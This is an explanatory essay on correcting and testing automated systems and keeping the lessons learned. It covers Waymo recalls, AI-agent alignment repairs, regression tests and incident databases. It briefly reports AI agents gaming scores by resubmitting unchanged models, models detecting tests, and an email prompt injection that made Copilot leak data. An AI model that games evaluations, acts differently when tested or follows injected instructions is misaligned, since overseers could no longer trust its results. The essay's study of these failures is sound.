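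A fairer comparison, though, is with 50 clerks who all misread the rule, perhaps because the guidance was unclear. They would also make 200 errors a month. If the office sends everyone a memo and 45 of them change what they do, the other five will still make 20 errors a month in total, and a new recruit who learns the job from one of the five may add four more. Once the office has corrected the program, the program makes no more of these errors.

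Before releasing the corrected program, the office can also run last month's 10,000 cases through it and list every decision that changes. If the correction is right, the list will contain exactly the 200 wrongful refusals. Being able to test a correction this way, which an office can't do with its clerks, is a better argument for automated systems than the speed at which the correction spreads.

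The correction has to be right, because a bad one spreads just as quickly as a good one. If it fixes the 200 wrongful refusals but introduces a mistake in 3% of the other 9,800 cases, the office goes from 200 errors a month to 294. Even a sensible correction can introduce mistakes. Suppose the program now converts everyone's wages to a monthly average. A student who earns £300 from a single week's work, and nothing else that month, should qualify. The program multiplies £300 by 52, divides by 12, gets £1,300 a month and refuses her claim, which the old rule would have accepted.

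### Waymo's school bus update

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, is a real test of this argument. It owns its cars and they share their driving software, so it can update all of them without asking anyone. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but it can usually fix the defect with a download, without sending the cars to a garage.

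One of these defects began in August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars were already designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature for keeping clear of priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the release. A change to one part of a system can cause errors in how another part works, so testing only the part that changed is not enough.

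The first known case was on 22 September. When NHTSA opened an investigation after an incident of this kind, it noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar earlier incidents were likely. One human driver's offence would be weak evidence of how other drivers behave. On 30 October, Waymo's safety committee decided to send out an urgent update before the next regular release, and all 3,067 affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, but there had been no collisions. Retraining as many human drivers would very likely take longer than 12 days.

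It is less clear whether the update worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA is investigating what caused the later incidents and whether the repair was adequate. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the agency has not yet reached a finding, that the total number of incidents is not public, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

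"Most" can mislead here, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the period after the repair was much longer. If there were ten incidents in those two months and 15 in the next ten months, most would have come after the repair, even though the rate had fallen from five a month to 1.5. An absence of citations doesn't prove success either, since a citation depends on a police officer or a camera being there.

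The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo taxis, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, in Transport Topics, reports that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district that certain updates were in place. But Waymo began sending out the urgent update that same day, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. To judge whether a repair worked, an investigator needs to know which version each car was running.

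### Two freeway pauses in one year

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 shows more clearly how a repair can be inadequate in new situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the events up to June.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them |
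| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| 16 to 29 June | Began to return to freeways on 25 June | Updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes in eight incidents | Released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
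| 9 November | Three entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after California banned it, and recalled 4,488 cars |

Waymo had found that its software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The June update addressed both problems rather than just patching the places where the cars had gone wrong. It made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help. Even so, there were 11 more incidents in the autumn.

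The June update may still have helped, because the fleet had grown, and nobody outside the company can compare the incident rates without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. It is also unclear whether the same defect caused the autumn incidents. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the description of the later defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which sounds similar to the earlier one but could have a different cause. The record does show that Waymo wrongly believed the problem was sufficiently under control to resume freeway driving.

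Waymo still had no permanent repair by 30 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company's temporary remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in this recall.

Restricting where Waymo's cars could drive was much faster than changing their software. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day, but took four weeks to begin sending out new software and almost two more to finish. It took the same approach to flooded roads. NHTSA records that all affected cars had new weather limits and updated maps by 20 April, while the full remedy was still in development. Such restrictions protect the public during the wait, but make the service less useful. They also remove a source of evidence, because Waymo cannot observe whether cars that stay off freeways would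 now handle a closed lane correctly. It has to test this another way, such as in simulation or with a person behind the wheel.

Waymo's other November recall went more smoothly. A car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer and there was a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, so the recall date is a poor guide to when the cars were dangerous.

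Human drivers also pass school buses and enter closed lanes, and no one can correct them all at once. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, and the company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. These comparisons don't show whether a particular repair worked. Waymo could distribute a correction to thousands of cars within two weeks, but after more than seven months it had still not finished working out the right correction for closed lanes.

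### Testing repairs on problems nobody trained for

The Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a controlled comparison of systems before and after a repair. Public recall records contain no such comparison. The researchers asked AI agents to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available language models, including deception, making claims that a source does not support, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

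Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a way of training the model, train it for about 30 minutes and receive a score. Each behaviour had between three and five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieved:

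share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model answered honestly 60% of the time before the repair and 80% afterwards, the repair closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues then combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the root. A repair that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 33%, but a geometric mean of zero. The benefits office's exception for four-weekly pay would fail a test like this because it does nothing for people on weekly pay.

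The agents never saw the questions in these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark entirely hidden from them, and rejected any repair that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring repair improved results on the hidden benchmark. The repairs chosen for further testing also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations used as a final test. But when the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. Similarly, a correction that an organisation builds around one embarrassing case may not work in other cases.

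On the seven behaviours for which experienced human researchers also proposed repairs, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised it. The more important finding here is that a repair can work well beyond the examples that produced it.

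Repairing one behaviour can also make another worse. In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair all ten behaviours in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of them. They also rejected attempts that made the model refuse more harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would look very safe. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the alignment test, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full training.

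These results cover behaviours that researchers had already defined and knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests only approximate real use, and that a repair may damage abilities they did not check. They did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Waymo's problem was harder in one respect, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a road crew can close a lane. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related worry that, in research people find difficult to judge, AI agents could produce convincing work that contains serious errors, and their developers would then be confident in a repair that had failed.

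### Why prohibitions pile up

An organisation under pressure often lacks the time and tests for this kind of repair, so it adds a prohibition instead. Li and Zhao call the result "guardrail accumulation". In one of their examples, a customer service policy is to show empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. An AI system follows the policy with a customer who only wants to know how much her refund will be, and the repeated sympathy makes her angrier.

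Li and Zhao would say that the system misjudged what the customer needed. The correction is then to find out whether the customer wants acknowledgement or a practical remedy, and to pass the conversation to a person if that remains unclear. This gives the person a more definite question to answer than an instruction to "escalate complex cases" would. If a manager instead concludes that empathy was the mistake and forbids it in conversations about refunds, a distressed customer who later asks about a refund will get no sympathy.

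Li and Zhao do not test their argument, but it is easy to see why prohibitions would accumulate. A prohibition takes minutes to write, shows a worried manager that somebody has acted, and doesn't require anyone to admit that the original policy was wrong. Removing one later is riskier, because whoever removes it will be blamed if the error returns. As prohibitions accumulate, they also begin to interfere with one another. A system with 20 of them has 190 pairs that could conflict, and few organisations will check them all.

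At the benefits office, the list of exceptions might start with four-weekly pay and grow to include weekly pay in months with five paydays and fortnightly pay in months with three. Each exception would be correct, but double-loop learning would require the office to stop treating pay received in a month as pay earned in that month, which would make all of them unnecessary. Being able to delete some older exceptions is a sign that a correction has reached the faulty assumption.

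Some prohibitions should still be permanent. An agent that processes benefit claims never needs to delete the claims database, so the office can make deletion impossible without first working out why an agent might attempt it. Other prohibitions make sense as temporary measures. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed", which at least gave a condition for lifting the restriction. An office can similarly record the reason for each prohibition, who is responsible for it and when to review it. Li and Zhao caution that staff can become less candid if lasting records of failures identify the people involved, so the record should describe the case without naming the clerk.

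### How many clean runs are enough

Whatever the correction, the office needs to know how much testing would reveal that it had failed. Suppose that an AI agent wrongly refused a claim in 1 of 200 test runs. The team changes its instructions, runs it another 200 times and sees no errors. If the change did nothing, and the agent still has a 1 in 200 chance of failing each time, the probability of 200 clean runs is:

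(199/200)^200 ≈ 0.37

A useless correction would therefore pass this test 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.5%, the team needs so many clean runs that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would produce them no more than 5% of the time:

0.995^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 598

A team needs about 600 runs without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.5%. Dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same number, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the team needs about 950 runs in total to support the 0.5% claim, and it has to plan for that possibility before the test starts.

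The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running 20 claims 30 times each produces 600 runs but covers only 20 situations. A test that includes no weekly-paid claimants cannot show how the agent treats them. The calculation also assumes that the team recognises every failure. If reviewers miss half of them, the team needs about 1,200 runs with no detected failures.

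The team must also keep the system unchanged during the test and report every attempt. If the correction is useless, a team that does the 200-run test three times still has a 75% chance of getting at least one clean result. Chen and colleagues found AI agents doing something similar. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, trying to get a better score by chance.

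Even 600 runs without a failure don't prove that the correction helped. With one failure in 200 runs, the original failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 36. If it was 1 in 1,000, the uncorrected agent would have had a 55% chance of passing the same 600-run test. The team can say that the failure rate is now probably below 0.5%, but to show that the correction helped, it has to test the old and new versions on the same cases.

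Replaying the original failure is much more efficient. If the old version fails four times in ten when the team reruns it from the moment before the error, six clean runs with the new version are enough, because the old version would produce six in a row only about 5% of the time. This tests only one situation, so the team should also vary details such as the pay frequency, the month and the number of jobs, and include plenty of claims that the old version decided correctly.

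The same arithmetic applies to people. A clerk who used to get 2% of cases wrong would have to decide 149 in a row correctly to give 95% confidence that she has improved. That would take about three weeks, with a supervisor reviewing every case, and she may be more careful while the supervisor is watching. Software can get through 600 test cases in an afternoon, but a capable model may also detect that it is being tested. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected repairs that made this more likely.

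No test covers everything, so it makes sense to release a correction gradually, as Waymo did with its school bus update. If the office sends 5% of its 10,000 monthly cases to the corrected program and leaves the rest with clerks, a new fault that affects 2% of cases will produce about ten errors in the first month instead of 200. Someone has to read all 500 of those decisions, including the approvals, because people don't appeal when they are wrongly paid.

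## Keeping the lesson when staff and models change

A correction that passes every test can still be lost within a year. The clerk who understood it may move to another department, a manager may shorten the guidance, and the developer may replace the model. The places where an organisation keeps what it has learned are called its organisational memory.

### Where lessons are kept and how they get lost

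Suppose the benefits office has learned to ask how often a claimant gets paid before it judges her monthly income. It could keep this lesson in at least seven places.

| Where the lesson is | What it looks like at the office | How the office can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| People's skill | A clerk who knows why pay frequency matters | She leaves, or stops deciding claims herself |
| Written procedure | Guidance on converting wages to a monthly average | Nobody reads it, or it stays in force after the law changes |
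| Form or fixed-rule program | A form that does the conversion | The office buys a different product |
| Training data | Past decisions with the wrongful refusals corrected | The developer trains the next model on other data |
| Instructions to a model | A line telling it to check pay frequency | Somebody trims the instructions, or a new model follows them less closely |
| An agent's memory file, where it saves notes for later tasks | A note about four-weekly pay | The agent doesn't open the file, or relies on an older note that says the opposite |
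| Test suite, a set of automatic tests | The claim from May, with the right answer | Nobody runs it, or somebody deletes it because it keeps failing |

Skill is the most flexible of these, because a clerk who understands the reason for a rule can handle a case that nobody foresaw. But skill is also private to the person who has it. A clerk who notices that a chatbot mishandles four-weekly pay may just stop asking it about pay, without telling anyone. In Texas McCombs' *Smart Machines Can Make Organizations Less Smart*, Sirkka Jarvenpaa, a professor of information management, says that public bodies in northern Europe found most of their staff using large language models, but that the organisations were not necessarily learning from it.

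Written procedures outlast the people who wrote them, but *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* notes that management's rules take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice. Fixed-rule software doesn't have this problem. In *Fading Memories*, Gerlach and Lange (2026) describe such software as a stable store of knowledge, whereas trained models drift. The world changes while a model's training data stay the same, so the model becomes less accurate and people have to repair it repeatedly.

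AI agents can lose a lesson between one task and the next because a conversation doesn't normally change the underlying model. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of requests to change the same software. For every model tested, the most common first failure was a regression, where the agent did what the new request asked but broke something that had worked before. Regressions made an existing test fail in 1,251 places, and in 1,111 of these the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agents were mostly breaking their own work. They could no longer see the conversations in which they had done that work, and they had never seen the tests.

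### Rules that outlast their reasons

An organisation can also keep a lesson for too long. Some of the prohibitions that pile up after incidents may guard against mistakes the current model no longer makes.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) uses a method that could help organisations keep lessons when staff and models change. For five past failures of coding agents, it replays the original task with and without the known fix. One fix was a prompt rule for an agent that kept estimating several hours for jobs that take minutes. Another was a program that blocks a command that had once wiped unsaved notes. The study also repeats two of the scenarios on older models to find out whether a failure had stopped because of the fix or because the models had improved.

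The benefits office could test its own prohibitions this way by removing one from a test copy of the system and replaying the incident that led to it. The office would need many more runs than the study's three per combination on the older models, because three runs can easily miss a rare error.

Old evidence has the same drawback as old rules. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulated organisations choosing between ways of working. In a stable environment, an organisation that kept all its evidence earned 0.480 per task, in the simulation's units, compared with 0.452 for one that repeatedly started afresh. But when the best and worst ways of working changed places, the accumulated evidence delayed the switch to the new best one. Wang recommends recording where each piece of evidence came from, what it applies to and when it expires. For the office, that would mean noting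 beside the pay-frequency rule that it depends on a monthly income limit. Somebody would then know to review the rule if the law moved to a weekly limit.

### How replacing people could narrow what an organisation learns

Even an office that stores its lessons carefully may have fewer new ones to store once a model makes its decisions. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, make the best-known argument for this, which supports the view that automated errors teach organisations less. It goes roughly as follows:

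1. People who do the same job develop different ways of doing it, because they deal with different cases and think about what they are doing.
2. A trained model works from statistical patterns in past decisions, so when it replaces those people, one way of deciding replaces many.
3. The organisation's routines become less varied, and its staff know less about why a routine works, where it applies and what it has in common with other work.
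4. With fewer alternatives to compare, the organisation becomes more prone to learning myopia, which means concentrating on what works here and now and neglecting what might work elsewhere or later.

Balasubramanian (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a firm with 100 applicants for a job. A model can pick the best five in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who doesn't fit the pattern. One could add that the firm will probably never find out, since it has no record of how a rejected candidate would have done. If 20 managers were hiring, one of them might take a chance on somebody unusual, and the firm could see how that person did.

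This is a theory, and the paper does not measure whether organisations that adopted machine learning went on to learn less. Balasubramanian and his co-authors also say that some conditions would weaken or strengthen the effect. At least two conditions follow from the argument. The variety has to be useful. If clerks differ only because some misread the guidance, the office loses nothing by ending those differences. Somebody also has to compare the different approaches, or the office won't learn from them. The finding that airlines learned more from accidents with varied causes fits the theory, though that finding has statistical problems.

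The theory is also older than today's AI systems, and Balasubramanian notes that the research did not consider generative AI. A language model that can explain a decision and suggest alternatives may narrow an organisation's thinking less than a scoring model would. But if every office in the country uses the same language model, they may all get the same suggestions.

### Simulations in which people and models both learn

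Simulations by Timo Sturm, Jin Gerlach and colleagues support the opposite conclusion. They extend a model that the organisation theorist James March published in 1991. In March's model, the world is a list of facts, and each member of an organisation has a right belief, a wrong belief or no opinion about each one. The organisation also has its own official beliefs. In every round, members adopt some of the official beliefs, and the organisation updates these by copying the members who are right about more facts than it is.

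In March's model, organisations ended up knowing more when members adopted the official beliefs slowly. Members who learn fast soon share the organisation's beliefs, including the wrong ones, so it can no longer learn from them. March calls slow learning exploration and fast learning exploitation. If the world changes after everyone agrees, the organisation needs newcomers with different beliefs.

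Sturm and his colleagues added machine learning systems. As Zhang (2023), in *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning of a human-machine hybrid*, explains, these systems take in knowledge from people, learn independently, and continuously add what they have learned to the organisation's knowledge. The researchers could vary how well the systems learned at the start, how much people adjusted them, and how turbulent the environment was, meaning how much the facts changed. Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, summarises the results:

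- Systems that learned well from the start reduced the need for people to explore, so members could learn quickly without harming the organisation.
- Adjustment by people mostly helped. When the system was already good and people were exploring, though, a moderate amount of adjustment worked best and more did harm, perhaps because people were replacing the system's sound beliefs with untested ones of their own.
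- In turbulent environments, good systems helped more as turbulence increased, but the organisation learned effectively only if people kept exploring and it quickly recorded what the most knowledgeable of them believed.

The last result qualifies the first, because an organisation that stops exploring while conditions are calm will be poorly prepared when they change. Sturm concludes that people should never be entirely "out of the loop" and warns against leaving adjustments to the IT department alone, because making them requires people who understand the work.

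These results depend on the assumptions of March's model. The organisation in it can tell which of its members know more than it does, which a real office often can't, and nobody gets worse at a job by no longer doing it. Balasubramanian's theory is about models that replace people, while in the simulations people and models learn side by side, so the theory and the simulations could both be right.

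Sturm's dissertation also describes a real firm where human traders worked alongside a trading system that learned from their choices. The traders used a wider range of trading algorithms than the system did. When the system recommended a particular algorithm, they chose others in 65% of trades. After retraining on all the traders' choices, the system recommended that algorithm even more often, but in other situations it changed its preferred strategy or added new ones. The traders and the system together did better than either alone. Sturm thought that moving more trades to the system would have risked stagnation if people had not also been learning from it, which is close to what Balasubramanian and colleagues predict. This is only one firm, and traders find out quickly whether a decision was good, which benefits clerks rarely do.

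It may also matter whether the human or the AI goes first. In *When Should AI Follow?*, Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) simulated a "human" who gave most weight to recent results and an "AI" that weighted all the results in its memory equally. The pair did best when the AI followed a human who had performed well, because the AI preserved and extended a good record. When the human had performed badly, the AI preserved the bad record too, and an agent that chose at random did better. They acknowledge that real AI systems do not learn by equal weighting and that some of their results follow closely from the rules they chose. Still, a model trained on ten years of clerks' decisions does inherit the clerks' mistakes.

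### What happens when the model is withdrawn

All these arguments for keeping people involved assume that they stay good at the work. *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) tested how people decide after losing a model's help. Its 291 participants in Britain each made 60 choices between a risky investment and a safe one. Before each choice, they saw tips from four fictional experts, whose reliability followed a hidden pattern. One expert, for instance, was right 80% of the time when the economy was good and 50% when it was bad. Participants learned the correct answer after every choice, so they could gradually work out whom to believe.

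About half of them also saw predictions from a model that was right roughly 85% of the time. After 30 choices the predictions stopped without warning. The table gives the share of choices that earned the most money.

| Participants | First 30 choices | Last 30 choices, with no predictions for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Never had predictions | 60.2% | 65.1% |
| Had predictions at first | 71.7% | 61.9% |
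| – of these, the first prediction was right | 72.1% | 61.4% |
| – of these, the first prediction was wrong | 69.2% | 65.4% |

After losing the model, people who had used it did worse than those who had never had it. While they had it, they followed it more and more, and became less likely to overrule it when it was wrong. But the gap was small and shrank from nearly five percentage points in the first five choices without the model to about one point in the last five. Over the whole experiment, people who started with the model still made more good choices, 66.8% against 62.7%.

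The last row is the most useful for designing training, but also the least certain. People who happened to see the model fail on their first choice relied on it less but kept most of its benefit, and later did as well as those who had never used it. However, this group had only about 18 people. The significance tests also seem to treat every choice as independent evidence, although each person made 30 in each half, so the differences look more certain than they are.

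Participants spent about half an hour learning a simple puzzle from scratch, so they resemble new clerks more than experienced ones. For evidence on experienced staff, Bauer and colleagues cite an earlier case study of accountants who had let software handle their firm's fixed assets. The accountants had lost some of their skill, but this became apparent only when they no longer had the software.

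When the world changes, models need repair, and Bauer and colleagues point out that experts then have to take over and make the new decisions from which the model can learn. If the experts are out of practice, the model learns from worse decisions. In *Fading Memories*, Gerlach and Lange propose that repeated cycles of using and repairing a model can speed up an organisation's loss of knowledge.

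One precaution is to have clerks decide some claims before they see the model's recommendation. If each of the 50 clerks did this for ten claims a month, the office would get 500 independent judgements to compare with the model's, and the clerks would stay in practice. Wang also points out that when a reviewer sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, nobody can tell from the record whether she reached the same conclusion independently or copied it.

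### Past incidents as permanent tests

The most direct way to keep a lesson is to turn the incident into a test. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) sets out a procedure for companies that run AI agents. After a failure, people who know the work write a test case that reproduces the failure without any sensitive details. The team uses this case while repairing the agent. Once the repair goes live, the case permanently joins a set of tests.

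When a case tests a safety rule, the agent must pass it several times in a row. An agent that still wrongly refuses the claim from May one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single trial, but a 59% chance of passing five in a row.

Like any replay, the test also has to recreate the conditions of the incident. *Chronicle* (2026) does this by recording everything the agent received at the time. A developer can then run a new version of one part and use the recording for the rest. On six recorded failures, these tests caught every incident when the repair was missing and passed when it was there. But the old model's recorded answers don't show how a new model would respond, so after a change of model, the new model has to run live in the test.

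A permanent test is useful only if it runs at the right time and measures the right thing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning past failures automatically whenever the model, its instructions or the main documents it consults change. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent whose developers maintained more than 300 tests. The tests checked that the software worked but not how well the agent did its job, and versions that did it noticeably worse passed them all and reached users.

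An AI model that writes the tests may treat the program's existing behaviour as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted 60,780 faults in 145 past software changes and had language models write tests for the faulty versions. For between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, the models wrote a test that required the faulty behaviour, and this happened more often than a test revealed the fault. At the benefits office, such a test might require the program to refuse anyone who received £1,800 in May. The test would then fail when somebody corrected the program, and a hurried developer might undo the correction. A person who knows the rules should therefore decide the right answer to each case.

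The right answer to a case can also change. If the income limit fell to £950 a month, the claimant from May, who averages £975, would no longer qualify, and a test that required the office to accept her would be wrong. This is a reason to doubt the rule that cases are only added. It makes more sense to keep the case, update its answer, and record why it is there, so that a later developer can tell whether the test is outdated or just inconvenient.

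People can take the same tests. A trainer can slip the May claim, with the name changed, into a new clerk's first batch of files and see whether she asks about pay frequency. The trainer should vary the other details too, since the clerk may have heard about the case. A model's test also needs varied details if its developer has trained it on the incident.

To check whether a lesson has been kept, an outside reviewer can pick a serious incident from two years ago and ask for the test that came out of it, the date the test was last run, and the version of the model it was run on. If that version is older than the one now deciding claims, nobody has checked whether the new model repeats the error. The reviewer can also have someone remove the correction from a copy of the system and run the test again. If the test still passes, it doesn't detect the error. For staff, the reviewer can ask how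 the most recently hired clerk handled the same case.

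## Passing lessons between organisations

The benefits office could remember for years how to treat four-weekly pay while an office in the next town wrongly refuses claimants who are paid that way. Commercial aviation is the usual example of an industry that shares its lessons well, and people who collect records of AI failures have tried to copy it.

### How aviation does it

In October 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach, and everyone on board died. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such a warning to pilots at other airlines.

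Aviation now has two main ways of passing on lessons. After an accident, an independent body investigates. In the United States the NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident. It can subpoena evidence, and because it does not regulate airlines, it isn't judging its own rules. International standards, known as Annex 13, make prevention the only purpose of an investigation and leave blame and liability to others, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. The investigating country must also publish its final report, within twelve months if possible. If it takes longer, ICAO's *Fact Sheet Accident Investigation* says, the country has to publish a statement on its progress at each anniversary. (ICAO is the UN's aviation agency.)

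Investigators can release urgent lessons long before they finish an investigation. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB found that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations in March, which the transportation secretary acted on immediately. The NTSB finished its investigation about ten months later.

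The other way is for people to report their own mistakes and near misses. A pilot who descends too early without causing an accident may be the only person who knows. The pilot also has good reason to keep quiet, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

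Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. Its analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The analysts are former controllers and mechanics and current or former pilots, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

The protection for reporters is limited. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that the agency will not use a report as evidence against anyone, but it can still act if it hears about a violation in some other way. It may then record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

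- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names. A pilot who knowingly breaks a rule also gets no waiver, so the scheme's limits are roughly those that just culture recommends.

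NASA receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million. From these it has issued about 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, roughly one for every 280 reports. Other reports go into a public database and a monthly newsletter. NASA says the reports contributed to a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit and to equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. It also admits that nobody can count the accidents it has prevented. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, it does not check whether reports are true, so an alert is a reason for the organisation that receives it to investigate.

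An airline that had no part in an incident can use these lessons because they contain enough technical detail. Pilots flying into Dulles needed to know which approach had misled the earlier crew and at what altitude, and a general reminder to be careful would not have helped them. Investigators can get that detail because they have the power to demand evidence and because people can describe their mistakes with less fear of punishment. The FAA can then make a change compulsory, which matters for airlines that would otherwise read the report and do nothing.

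### What AI incident databases lack

The AI Incident Database was meant to do for AI what aviation incident databases do for flying. But its editors have no power to demand evidence and rely mostly on news articles that people send in. Journalists seldom hear about near misses and usually can't say which part of a system failed.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and 4,743 linked reports. Since 2023 the editors had been trying to fill the gap in technical detail by recording responses from the developers and deployers involved. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports labelled as responses of this kind, covering 48 incidents. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The others included reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators, and comments that journalists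 or regulators had obtained from companies. In those comments, the companies often blamed a user or supplier.

None of the five official responses contained enough technical detail for another organisation to avoid the same fault. One was a Microsoft blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, about a chatbot that had posted racist messages on Twitter within a day of its release. Like the other responses, it promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would do differently.

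Companies' responses also seemed to depend on who had been harmed. Microsoft wrote a blog post after it harmed users, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when it harmed another organisation. These are single cases, and the database over-represents incidents that English-language journalists find surprising. Still, Richards and colleagues found no sign that knowing who was responsible made a response more likely. Incidents with an unknown developer and deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents that received a response. Most of them involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people demanding action.

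One such incident led to a kind of shared learning. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, parents organised, the school promised to teach students about the misuse of AI, and legislators proposed new laws. Richards and colleagues argue that the database is most useful as a record of responses like these, which show how a society decides who should answer for AI. Such a record is valuable, but it won't help engineers find faults in a system.

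They also mention an exception that supports the comparison with aviation. In 2022 the researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in the first crash in which an autonomous car killed a pedestrian. He could do this because the crash was a transport accident, so official investigators had the power to investigate it and had published detailed reports. The technology was no easier to understand than in many of the other incidents.

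### A registry of agent failures

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, try to get more technical detail from public sources. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Removing 115 duplicates left 487 records of events involving AI agents and similar systems. Each record needed a working source and a quotation that supported it.

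Each record in the registry has separate labels for who or what acted, how the event became public and whether anyone suffered real harm. For example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without anyone clicking on it. Kumar and colleagues classify this as a demonstration because they found no evidence that a customer had lost anything. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them all but could see the first person's choices. The registry therefore has no measure of how often two people working independently would agree.

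In 336 records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. As the figures for the whole registry show, this doesn't mean that agents cause harm a quarter of the time, or that a quarter of their failures cause harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
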